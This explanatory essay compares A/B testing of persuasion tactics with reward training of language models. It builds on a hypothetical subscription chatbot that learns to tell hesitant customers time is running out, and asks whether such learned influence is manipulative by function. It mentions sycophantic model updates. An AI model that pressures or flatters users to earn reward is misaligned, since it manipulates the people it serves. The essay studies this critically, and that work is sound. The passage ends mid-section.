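# How A/B testing of persuasion tactics differs from gradient descent on AI models, and whether the differences bear on manipulation

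## What do an A/B test and a gradient step each do?

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company shows randomly assigned users different versions, or variants, of something such as a web page and compares a measured outcome. Google's engineers ran their first A/B test in 2000 to find out how many search results to put on a page, according to an explainer in The Conversation. Gradient descent is the procedure developers use to train AI models. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, each by a small amount in the direction that improves a score. Nearly everything a chatbot does results from this procedure, including how it argues, reassures and persuades.

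A/B testing and gradient descent can both produce a persuasive tactic that nobody planned. A tactic here is any repeatable way of influencing people, such as a countdown timer or an appeal to guilt. A company that tests its pages for sales may end up with a page that frightens customers into buying, and a developer who trains a model to please users may end up with a model that flatters them. Some philosophers want to be able to call such influence manipulative without showing that anyone intended it. They look instead at its function, in particular its selected-effects function, which is the past effect for which a selection process kept it. Whether a trained model's persuasion has such a function depends on what training does to the model and how closely that resembles testing tactics on customers.

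A hypothetical subscription firm wants fewer cancellations. Its customers can cancel on a web page or through a support chatbot. The firm improves the page with an A/B test and the chatbot with gradient descent. In both cases, it counts a customer as staying if the visit or chat ends without a cancellation.

### One round of an A/B test

Someone first has to write the variants. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) handbook on online experiments, calls the existing version the control and the changed version the treatment. The firm's control is its plain cancellation page, and its treatment is the same page with a countdown timer, which a designer added hoping that time pressure would make people hesitate.

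Software then randomly assigns 10,000 of the customers who open the page to the plain version and 10,000 to the timer, and anyone who comes back sees the same version as before. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) explains that random assignment balances the characteristics of users between the groups, so that a company can attribute a difference in outcome to the change it made. Without it, the firm could easily mistake a correlation for an effect. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the example of Microsoft Office 365, where subscribers who saw more error messages and crashes cancelled less often. Heavy users run into more crashes and also cancel less, so the correlation doesn't show that crashes keep people subscribed.

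Before the test starts, the firm also has to decide what to measure. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend a single metric that a company can measure within a couple of weeks and that predicts what it wants in the long run. Profit is a poor choice because a company can increase it for two weeks by raising prices, then do worse later. The subscription firm uses a cruder metric, the share of customers who stay. That share rises equally whether a customer stays after reconsidering the service or after panicking at the clock.

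At the end, 600 of the 10,000 customers with the plain page have stayed, which is 6%, and 700 of the 10,000 with the timer, which is 7%. Chance alone will nearly always produce some gap, so the analyst checks whether this one is larger than chance would plausibly give. With thousands of users in each group, Kohavi and Longbotham note, the averages follow a normal distribution closely enough for a standard test. The analyst divides the observed difference by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that luck typically produces. If the timer made no difference, both groups would share a rate of about 6.5%, which gives

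z = (0.07 − 0.06) / √(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.01 / 0.0035 ≈ 2.9

A z of 2.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. If the timer had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up in about four tests out of a thousand. Companies commonly act on p-values below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the timer is useless. The estimated effect is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. To check that the testing system works, Kohavi and Longbotham advise companies to regularly run tests in which both groups see the same page. About one in twenty of those should still come out as "significant".

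The firm now makes the timer page the default for everybody and drops the plain one. It can then start again from the new page. *Ascend by Evolv* (Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues, 2020), a paper about automating this work, describes the manual cycle in much the same way: an expert writes designs, the company adopts the one that does significantly better, and the expert changes it further. The paper compares each round to one step of hill-climbing, which is like a walker in fog trying a nearby spot and moving there if it is higher. The walker can get stuck on a small hill when there is a bigger one across the valley, and the paper lists this among the method's weaknesses.

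Nobody in this cycle needs to know why a version won. In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the text from the line below. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that the idea sat in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours an automatic alert went off because revenue looked too high to be true. Revenue really had risen by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and that measurement was enough for Bing to adopt the change.

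### How developers set a model's weights

A language model is in effect a very large formula that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A program writes a reply by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. The weights are the adjustable constants in the formula, and a large chatbot has billions of them. A model's disposition, meaning its tendency to behave a certain way in a certain kind of situation, comes from all the weights together, and nobody writes a separate line for politeness or pressure.

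In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of existing text, much of it from the web, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because it is extending a list of questions. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is the same next-token training on example conversations.

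Next comes preference training. People read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the model on those judgments. Since people cannot grade every reply that a model writes during training, developers often train a second model to predict the judgments. This is the reward model, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the saving of human effort as the reason for having it. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single number r(x, y). Its training usually pushes down the quantity

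−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where y is the reply that people preferred, y′ is the one they turned down, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the score of the preferred reply pulls ahead of the other. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot's weights on the pairs directly.

The reward model's scores then feed into reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained writes its own replies, each reply gets a number called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring replies more probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an overly flattering update to ChatGPT, describes the process in much the same way. It lists several things that are combined in the reward, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. A reward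 can also come from something other than a reward model, such as an automatic check of a sum or an event like a sale.

Lambert's simplest example of reinforcement learning is a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes it learns, without being programmed with the rule, to heat the room when it is cold.

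Training in practice is more complicated than this sequence. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, whose training became the template for the field, went through the stages once, with about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. By 2026, according to Lambert, developers were putting leading models through many rounds, and some were training separate specialist models and then combining their skills in one final model. The basic update in the reinforcement learning stage has changed much less.

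### The update

Lambert writes it in one line:

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights at once. J(θ) is the expected reward, the average that the model would earn over all the prompts it might meet and all the replies it might give. The gradient, ∇J(θ), is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the expected reward would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. The step size α is a small positive number that the developers choose. So the new weights equal the old weights plus the step size times the gradient of expected reward. Every weight moves a little in the direction that raises the average reward, and the weights that matter most for it move furthest. (Strictly speaking this is gradient *ascent*. The usual name comes from the habit of minimising an error, and climbing a reward is the same as descending its negative.)

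There is an obvious difficulty. Nobody can compute J, which averages over every reply the model could possibly write, and no formula links the weights to whether a customer cancels. The policy gradient gets round this ("policy" is the field's word for the rule that picks an action, here the model itself). It starts from a reply that the model has actually given and works out which change in the weights would make that same reply more probable. This calculation needs only the model and nothing about the customer. It then multiplies the change by how well the reply did compared with the average:

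change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(reply | prompt)

where π is the probability that the model gives this reply to this prompt. A reply with above-average reward becomes more probable and one with below-average reward becomes less so. Lambert explains that subtracting the average leaves the expected direction of the update as it was and makes the individual updates less noisy.

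One reward normally covers a whole reply, so simpler versions of the method apply the same reward to every token in it. If a reply contains both an apology and a threat, training encourages or discourages them together. It can separate their effects only over many replies, including some that contain the apology without the threat. Developers also often restrain how much training changes the model, for example with a penalty for drifting from the starting model or a limit on how far one update can shift the probabilities.

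### One round for the chatbot

The subscription firm has a chatbot that has been through pretraining and preference training talk to customers who want to cancel. The reward is 1 if the customer stays and 0 if not.

The arithmetic is easier to follow for a model with a single weight, w, which determines how often the chatbot tells the customer that time is running out. Suppose it initially does this in 10% of chats because its pretraining text included sales talk. Suppose also that, as in the web page example, 7% of customers stay after an urgent reply and 6% after a plain one. If p is the probability of an urgent reply, the expected reward is 0.06 + 0.01p. With the usual link between a weight and a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the slope of the expected reward with respect to w is 0.01 × p × (1 − p), or 0.0009 at p = 0.1. A gradient step with a step size of 1 therefore raises w by 0.0009,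 which raises the chance of an urgent reply from 10% to about 10.008%.

The firm does not know the two rates, so it estimates the slope from a batch of, say, 1,000 chats. In a typical batch, 7 customers out of 100 stay after an urgent reply and 54 out of 900 stay after a plain one, for an average reward of 0.061. Subtracting this average from each chat's reward gives +0.939 if the customer stayed and −0.061 if the customer left. These values add up to +0.9 for the urgent replies and −0.9 for the plain ones, so the update moves probability from plain to urgent by the tiny amount above.

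In an unlucky batch, only 4 of the 100 customers stay after an urgent reply. The update then goes the other way, and twice as far. With batches of this size, the update goes in the wrong direction somewhat more than a third of the time. The firm needed a significance test before changing the page, but training updates the weights after each batch without one. It relies instead on repetition, which lets the errors largely cancel while the small true slope adds up. After roughly 2,700 steps of this size, the chatbot would tell nine out of ten customers that time is running out. A firm that wanted faster results would choose a larger step and accept larger swings.

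A gradient step on a real chatbot updates billions of weights at once, rather than a single weight for urgency. All of these weights also help produce the model's other replies.

### What has changed at the end

After its test, the firm has a different default page. The timer on that page is the same one that 10,000 customers saw during the test, but more people will now see it. After one update, the chatbot has slightly different weights. It writes the next customer a new reply, which is slightly more likely to convey urgency, rather than reusing one the firm selected. A designer made the timer and could explain its purpose, whereas no employee wrote the chatbot's urgent line, and the firm's engineers may find out about it only if they read the transcripts.

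Companies also combine the two procedures. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which the variant is a whole trained model. It shows this candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side replies, and how they use the product.

The comparison between testing tactics and training models runs along these dimensions:

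| Dimension | What to ask of each process |
|---|---|
| What is selected | Does the process keep or discard a tactic, a reply or a set of weights? |
| Population and lineage | Do several versions compete and leave successors, or does one thing change over time? |
| Search space | Where do the candidates come from, and how far can they depart from what already exists? |
| Number of rounds | How often does the cycle repeat, and how large is each change? |
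| Source of feedback | Does the score come from the people under influence or from a stand-in for them? |
| Carry-over to new situations | Does a tactic that did well in one setting turn up in others? |
| Human gatekeeping | Who can look at the result, and block it, before it reaches users? |

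## What would make persuasion manipulative by function?

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation depend on what the manipulator intended. They apply easily to the subscription firm's countdown timer, because its designer meant it to influence customers, but are harder to apply to the chatbot's urgent line, because nobody wrote it.

### Manipulation as something a person means to do

Much of the debate goes back to the philosophers Robert Noggle and Marcia Baron, as Graff (2025) explains in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. For Noggle, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that the manipulator accepts. A salesman who says that only two are left when he knows the warehouse is full is trying to create a belief that fails the standard of truth. Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much, by the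 wrong means or towards the wrong ends. She allows that the intent can be subconscious. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) take her to require only that the manipulator intends some aim and is reckless about how to reach it.

There is a good reason to require something of this kind. Graff imagines Alice, who feels bad about her evenings at home because her social media feed is full of friends at parties. Her friend Brandon happens to message her about a concert just then, and she says yes while her judgment is impaired. Brandon has influenced her, but he knew nothing about her state and would have sent the same message anyway, so it would be odd to say that he manipulated her. Graff allows that there may be exceptions, and cites the philosopher Kate Manne for possible cases of manipulation without intent.

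In a variation of this case, Alice sees a concert advertisement instead of Brandon's message. A ranking algorithm trained on clicks picked the advertisement. It also reaches her when she is insecure, but this time not by luck, because the algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements in the evening. Graff looks for a manipulative intention in the company, its employees and the algorithm, and finds none that is safe to rely on.

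Philosophers who accept that groups have intentions mostly reduce those intentions to the intentions of the members. One could instead credit a company with whatever intention best explains its decisions and statements, but companies control their statements carefully. Google has advised app makers to consider several ways of making money, and other philosophers have quoted this advice as a sign of a manipulative mind. Graff replies that the advice doesn't mention any particular kind of influence.

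Intent is no easier to find among the employees. An organisation may be able to foresee a harm that no single person in it could, and people can't intend what they couldn't foresee. In the subscription firm, a manager asked for fewer cancellations, one engineer defined the reward, and another ran the training. Baron's standard would cover a manager who suspected that the chatbot might start pressuring people and didn't care, but not a firm whose staff reasonably expected the chatbot to get better at explaining the service.

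Graff thinks it unwise to rest a complaint about online influence on the disputed claim that an algorithm has intentions. Carroll and colleagues offer engineers a less demanding notion of intention, in which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. One definition they review has four conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. To check these, an investigator needs to know what the system predicts and what it is aiming at, but a language model doesn't store either in a readable form. Even this less demanding notion would exclude the subscription firm's single-weight chatbot, because the chatbot doesn't plan.

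### An influence that occurs because it works

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short essay by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, rejects the idea that manipulation is any influence, intended or not, that bypasses a person's rational decision-making. Its counterexample is Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated him, even though the stranger's appearance affected him without passing through his reasoning.

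The same philosophers had proposed a way to avoid the problem in *Manipulative Machines* (2022). Under their explanation condition, a behaviour or feature that influences someone is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence that person, or relevantly similar people, in that way. By this test, Daniel's stranger does not manipulate him, because the stranger's looks are not explained by how Daniel would react to them. Brandon does not manipulate Alice either, because the effect on her judgment was not part of why he wrote to her.

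The condition applies to things without minds. Suppose rain leaves a patch of mud on a pavement, and pedestrians who step round it pass closer to a baker's window, where some of them buy a cake that they hadn't planned on. The mud influences them, but it would lie there just the same if nobody ever bought anything. Now suppose that the baker has a sweeping machine that tries different routes and keeps to whichever go with higher takings. After a few weeks it reliably leaves that patch dirty. The mud is now there partly because of what it does to pedestrians, although neither the baker nor the machine ever had a thought about it. (Walking round mud is hardly a failure of reason, so this still isn't manipulation. The explanation condition is necessary and not sufficient.)

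Daniel's stranger could also be classified differently if the lookalike worked in a wine shop that tries out several assistants and keeps whoever sells most. Sales still wouldn't explain why this assistant has that face, but they may explain why somebody with that face is behind the counter, if customers like Daniel buy more from people who remind them of someone. Whether the explanation condition holds can therefore depend on whether one asks why a thing exists or why people encounter it. Similarly, in the A/B test of the timer, the designer's idea explains why there is a timer, and the test result explains why every customer now sees it.

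The essay's main example is a hypothetical algorithm at Instagram. An engineer builds it to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows American users of all kinds far-right videos urging insurrection and advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer didn't expect this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to, so the condition holds. According to the essay, the algorithm is the manipulator, and the company has a duty to take precautions before releasing it.

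Because the condition says "partly", an influence can also have other causes, such as a designer's sense of style in an A/B test or the sales talk in a model's pretraining text. The condition also includes people relevantly like the target, so the firm need not have tried the tactic on this customer before. A customer who opens the timer page today wasn't in the test, but she sees the timer because it retained customers like her.

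This kind of explanation differs from an incentive, although writers on AI often discuss the two together. Carroll and colleagues say, informally, that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. They also describe how to find incentives with a diagram of causes and effects. If a path leads from the system's decision to its reward through some variable, the system has an incentive to control that variable. In the subscription firm, a path leads from the chatbot's reply through the customer's sense of urgency to the customer staying, which earns the reward. The chatbot therefore has an incentive to control that sense of urgency even before training begins.

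Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with an incentive to manipulate may never act on it, because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training gets stuck on another strategy. A system can also behave manipulatively without the incentive. Their extreme case is a model with random weights that produces a manipulative reply by chance, and a more ordinary cause is imitation of manipulative text from the internet. The subscription chatbot's first urgent replies came from such imitation, and only their later spread happened because urgency had kept earlier customers from leaving. The explanation condition depends on what training actually rewarded and what followed from that, so an incentive, which concerns only what training could reward, isn't enough to meet it.

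### Influence without concern for reasons

The explanation condition doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice. A chatbot might tell departing customers that they have already paid until June, and do so more often over time because customers who hear this tend to stay until then. The chatbot gives this reply because of its effect on people, but the reply is also true and something they would want to know. Pepp and colleagues distinguish manipulation from good advice by whether the influence bypasses rational decision-making. The philosopher Michael Klenk uses a different criterion.

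*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) presents the indifference view, on which influence is manipulative if it aims at some goal and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of means. Klenk takes an example from Moti Gorin about a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. She would use something else if it worked better. On the indifference view, she is manipulating the voters even though everything she tells them is true and relevant.

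Klenk's earlier paper *(Online) Manipulation* still worded the view in terms of a person's aims: a manipulator intends someone to do, think or feel something and disregards whether the chosen method reveals any reasons that person may have for it. Klenk also argues there against the popular idea that manipulation must be hidden, using a case from Anne Barnhill. A father keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she takes a trip to New York, and she cancels out of guilt. The guilt trip is not hidden but still looks like manipulation, and the same could be true of a countdown clock in large red digits.

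By 2024 Klenk had widened his account from a person's aims to functions. Influence has to be purposeful to count as manipulation, which rules out accidents like Daniel's stranger, but an influence is purposeful if its function is to affect people, whether or not anybody intended the effect. His example is the "roach motel", a design that makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. Its function is to lock users in, and this function explains the design. YouTube's algorithm for choosing the next video has the function of keeping people watching, and its choices don't depend on whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch. Sometimes an executive has admitted to a bad purpose, as Facebook's former president Sean Parker did when he said that the company knew it was exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Even then, Klenk thinks the connection between that purpose and what one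 user sees on one evening is tenuous, and the function is easier to establish.

The indifference view and the explanation condition lead to different conclusions on the reply about June. Pepp and colleagues would not count it as manipulation, because its content engages the customer's reasoning. Klenk would, if the chatbot gives it only because it helps retain customers. To test such cases, he suggests comparing the means a system actually uses with the means it would use if it aimed to reveal reasons. A chatbot that aimed to inform would also mention June to customers who would be more likely to leave after hearing the news.

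### What a selected-effects function is

Klenk's view needs a clear sense of "function", but scientists use the word in more than one way. The philosopher Garson, following Karen Neander, separates a minimal sense from a proper one. In the minimal sense, a thing's function is whatever its structure allows it to do. A kneecap allows the knee to extend, and a crushed kneecap allows something else. The proper sense distinguishes a function from a side effect and from a malfunction. The heart's function is to pump blood, and the beating sound it makes is a side effect. A heart that stops is malfunctioning because it fails to do something it is supposed to do.

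The selected-effects theory of proper functions was developed by Neander and Ruth Millikan in the 1980s. In its traditional form, it holds that the function of a trait is whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for. Garson's example is the stripes of zebras. According to the leading theory of why zebras have them, tsetse flies dislike landing on striped surfaces, and the function of the stripes is to keep biting flies away. This explanation is not circular, because it uses the effects of earlier stripes to explain later ones. Stripes deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, and that is part of the reason zebras have stripes today.

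The timer fits this pattern fairly well, since customers see it now because it won its test. Other features of the winning page, such as a slightly different shade of grey in the background, may be by-products, meaning that they were kept because of the same test but had no effect that helped the page win it.

Because a thing's function depends on its history, it can have a function that it can no longer perform. Suppose customers learn that nothing happens when the timer reaches zero, and it no longer retains anyone. Retaining customers is still its function, but it now fails at it. This helps in judging manipulation, since a tactic doesn't become innocent when people see through it. Garson's word "recently" limits how long the old function lasts. If the firm later keeps the timer only because a new law requires it to show how long a cancellation form stays open, the old function will fade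 as the new history builds up.

A trait can also have a function while being rare. Garson mentions the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1% of males look like females. Selection may keep that form at a low frequency. Similarly, an urgent line could have a function without appearing in most of a chatbot's conversations. It might appear only with the few customers on whom it works.

It is harder to say exactly which of the timer's effects is its function. The firm's test recorded only whether customers stayed, but the timer's function can also include how it kept them. Natural selection, too, depends only on which animals survive and reproduce, yet biologists say that stripes are for deterring flies, because that is how the stripes helped. By the same reasoning, if the timer kept people by making them panic, then causing panic is part of its function even though nobody measured it. If it kept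 them by giving them a moment to reconsider, its function is more innocent. To find out more, the firm could test a third page with the same clock and a plain statement that nothing expires. If the extra percentage point of retention disappeared, the original timer probably worked through false urgency.

A thing's function in this sense doesn't depend on how anyone now describes or values it. Some selection processes involve minds, as when people choose which artefacts to keep, but once made, those choices are historical facts. So the firm can't change the timer's function by calling it a helpful reminder.

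All these are direct functions, which an item has because earlier examples of the same trait were selected. Millikan also recognises derived functions. For example, a chameleon on an unfamiliar background may turn a colour that no chameleon has been before. That colour has no history of selection, so it gets its function of concealment from the mechanism that produced it, which was selected because matching skin to surroundings helped earlier chameleons. Chatbots constantly write new sentences, so derived functions will matter to whether trained dispositions carry over to new situations.

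Pepp and colleagues require only that an influence occurs partly because of its tendency to affect people. Selection is one way to meet this explanation condition, but there are others. A swindler who improvises a lie for one victim uses it because he foresees that it will work, so the lie meets the condition without any history of earlier successes. A machine that planned its replies by predicting the listener's reaction would also meet it. If gradient descent is not a selection process, trained persuasion would lack a direct selected-effects function, but it could still meet the explanation condition.

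### Three separate questions

Asking whether persuasion is manipulative by function combines three questions: whether the behaviour exists because of its effect on people, whether that effect is to manipulate them or inform them, and whether the behaviour's history counts as selection. The following cases show how the answers can differ.

| Case | Does it occur because of its effect on people? | Is the effect manipulative? | Is there a history of selection? |
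|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger at Daniel's dinner | No | It bypasses his reasoning, but that alone isn't enough | No |
| The swindler's improvised lie | Yes, because he foresaw the effect | Yes | No |
| A true reminder that wins an A/B test | Yes | No for Pepp and colleagues; yes for Klenk if retention is the only reason for using it | Yes, between two variants |
| A countdown timer that wins although nothing expires | Yes | Yes, if false urgency is what keeps people | Yes, between two variants |
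| The chatbot's urgent line after training on cancellations | Yes, in large part | Yes, if there is no real deadline | Disputed |

The dispute in the last row is about whether gradual changes to a single model amount to selection. Under Garson's own version of the theory, only processes that happen in a population count, and it isn't obvious that a single chatbot contains a population.

The middle question is about psychology and ethics, so details about weights or test groups can't answer it. Two firms could use the same A/B testing procedure, one to compare honest explanations and the other to compare scare stories. The winning messages would be selected in the same way but would affect customers' reasoning very differently. Differences between testing and training bear mainly on the other two questions, although they may also affect how likely each process is to find manipulative tactics.

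### Objections to judging influence by function

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues that an algorithm can manipulate in more than the loose sense in which a thermostat "wants" the room warm. Its example is the Instagram engineer, who had no idea what the algorithm would end up showing. If "the algorithm manipulates" were shorthand for "the engineer manipulates", it would be false. The word "function" also needs a stricter sense than the minimal one, in which almost anything does something that a critic could call its function. To say that something has a selected-effects function is to make a claim about its past, and that claim can be wrong. For example, the mud that the rain left has no such function, and neither does the shade of grey on the winning page.

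Graff thinks the explanation condition moves in the right direction, but he has the more practical worry that the outputs of complex learning algorithms are often impossible to explain. If nobody can say why a platform showed Alice that advertisement, nobody can show that it did so because of the effect on her. The platform shouldn't escape blame just because its algorithm's outputs can't be explained.

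The condition, though, requires explaining only why a model acquired a disposition. Explaining how billions of weights turned one prompt into one reply is usually beyond anybody. But to explain why a model has come to pressure customers more often than it used to, an investigator can look at what the reward measured, compare the model before and after training, and train another copy with a different reward, all without interpreting the weights. Similarly, Bing's engineers didn't need a theory of their users' minds to know that the longer headlines stayed because they raised revenue. Graff's worry still has some force when the reward combines many things, as it did in the ChatGPT training that OpenAI described, because it may be unclear which part of the reward favoured a disposition. An outsider without the training records can do little more than guess.

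The functional accounts may also count too much as manipulation. Klenk names this as an open problem for the indifference view, under which generative AI as a whole could count as manipulative. The subscription firm's chatbot, for example, earns reward only when customers stay, so training favoured even its helpful replies for keeping customers rather than for informing them.

Klenk can answer that calling an influence manipulative doesn't by itself mean it is wrong, and *(Online) Manipulation* says so explicitly. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them the reasons, which makes them manipulators on his definition, and he suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. This answer is consistent, but it classes all the firm's replies as manipulative and doesn't help the firm find the ones to fix. Pepp and colleagues can give a different answer, because they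 also require that the influence bypass the person's reasoning. On their definition, the false deadline is still manipulative but the reminder about June is not. However, applying that definition requires an account of what counts as bypassing. Carroll and colleagues mention an earlier definition for AI systems that included bypassed deliberation among its harms, and its proponents admitted that it might cover a story that merely plays on the emotions.

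The narrower account is more useful for comparing A/B tests and training. If everything that either process optimises for retention is manipulative, the differences between the processes can't affect the verdict. Klenk's view is still a good reminder that true statements can be part of manipulation. A chatbot might tell customers only true things but omit whatever would make them leave.

Graff's main objection is that manipulation may be the wrong charge. He proposes that online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. Autonomy in his sense involves being able to act on good reasons and making choices that fit one's own commitments. Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French. Going to the concert may be a good idea on any single night, but if the feed keeps reaching her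 when she feels insecure, her evenings stop reflecting her decision. On this view the platform's fault is negligence. A housing company whose building collapses on its tenants is to blame whatever it intended, and people who expose others to asbestos have wronged them even if nobody falls ill. Graff leaves open whether the platform's influence is also manipulation, because he thinks the wrong can be identified without settling that.

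Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also starts from the victim's perspective, but keeps the word "manipulation". He distinguishes being manipulative from being manipulated, and argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. His example is Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife has betrayed him. Klenk argues that what is wrong with Othello's beliefs would be the same if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. On this account, people could be manipulated by technology that has no intentions and perhaps no agency.

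Graff is probably right about blame. A firm that releases a chatbot likely to frighten customers has done something wrong whether the fear has a function or is a by-product, and Pepp and colleagues come close to his view when they ask companies to take precautions before release. The function matters more for predicting what will happen next, because rewarding a chatbot when frightened customers stay can make it better at frightening them. If the urgent line is left over from pretraining, the firm can train it away and reasonably hope that it stays away. But if the line is there because it keeps customers, and the firm goes on rewarding the chatbot for keeping them, the next round of training may bring the same pressure back in different words.

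## What is selected: a tactic, a reply or a set of weights?

After an A/B test, the subscription firm keeps or drops a whole page. It is harder to identify what training selects in the chatbot, because the chatbot may never repeat the rewarded reply, and only small changes to a great many weights persist. Anyone who claims that training selected the chatbot's urgency because it keeps customers therefore has to explain what "urgency" refers to, which could be certain sentences, certain weights, or a habit that shows up across many chats.

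### Candidates inside the chatbot

Biologists and philosophers have argued over a similar problem. The philosopher David Hull, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, distinguished in 1980 between replicators, such as genes, which produce copies of themselves, and interactors, such as deer, which deal with the environment. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, hold that interactors are the causal unit of selection.

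The timer page fills both roles, since customers see it and the firm then shows copies of it to everybody. Training splits the roles between the reply, which the customer sees, and the weights, which carry the result forward. (Whether a stream of replies is enough like a population for this to count as selection is a separate question.) A reply can explain a particular update. If a customer read that a discount ends tonight and stayed, that reply was rewarded and the weights changed. The reply can explain the differently worded warning that another customer reads next month only through that change in the weights.

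A weight's effect depends on the other weights, so one that promotes urgency now may do something else once the others have changed. This makes it hard to credit weights individually, even though the gradient has an entry for each one. *Why the Gene Will Not Return* (Lloyd, 2005) argues against a similar idea in biology, that genes allow an independent causal account of every selection process.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes only a limited part of a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had the same values. They then repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Under two different algorithms, the second model matched the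 first in 94.0% and 90.5% of its weights, and in all of them under a slightly looser standard of equality. The changed weights were still spread across nearly every layer.

Many weights appear not to change during training because of the way computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that gradients reach nearly all the weights, but rounding erases most of the small updates. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues increased the step size in *The Path Not Taken* (2025), most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also compared five models that developers had trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer they examined closely, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about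 58%, against about 43% expected by chance. Which weights change therefore depends heavily on the starting model, so a list of them is poor evidence of what the developers rewarded, though the direction of each change could still differ between runs.

A company releases all of a model's weights together, and when OpenAI tests a candidate model on users before a launch, it keeps or drops the full set. One could therefore say instead that the full set of weights is selected. But the same weights also produce the chatbot's spelling and its knowledge of refund rules, so selection of the full set can't explain why urgency in particular became more common.

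Circuits are groups of weights within the model that together carry out a recognisable step, such as detecting that a customer sounds unsure. A circuit would explain how the chatbot writes the urgent line, but not why training made the line more frequent. The same circuit might also help the chatbot apologise.

The disposition fits the explanation best. "Tells hesitant customers that time is running out" describes something that earlier versions of the chatbot did and were rewarded for, and that later versions do more often. The description leaves open how the model does it. One difficulty is that the behaviour could also be described more broadly, as pressure in general, or more narrowly, as pressure on customers who mention money.

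### Selection of a thing and selection for a property

Whichever unit one chooses, only some of its many features will have helped it succeed. The standard way to describe this is the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* a trait. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) says there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

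His 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* illustrates the difference with his young son's toy, in a passage reproduced by the blog Hodges' Model (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Shaking the cylinder sorts balls by size, with the smallest at the bottom. Suppose all the smallest balls are green. There is then selection of green balls, but selection for small size only. A red ball of the same size would also have reached the bottom, because color doesn't affect how far a ball falls.

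Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection can make this distinction. Every animal whose heart pumps also has a heart that thumps, so whatever favours pumping favours thumping too, and nature has no mind with which to prefer the pumping. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that "selection for" describes a causal relation, and that people routinely separate causes from what accompanies them. Someone who wonders whether whisky or ice makes them tipsy can leave out each in turn. Geneticists do much the same when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. These tests require experimenters with minds, but the causal process they uncover does not. Likewise, a feature can be what earned the reward in training even if no engineer had it in mind.

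### A page with two changes

Suppose the firm's designer had changed two things at once, adding the countdown timer and replacing a muddled price table with a clear one. If the new page kept 7% of customers and the old one 6%, the firm would adopt the new page. It would then have selected both features, but the result wouldn't show which of them kept the extra customers.

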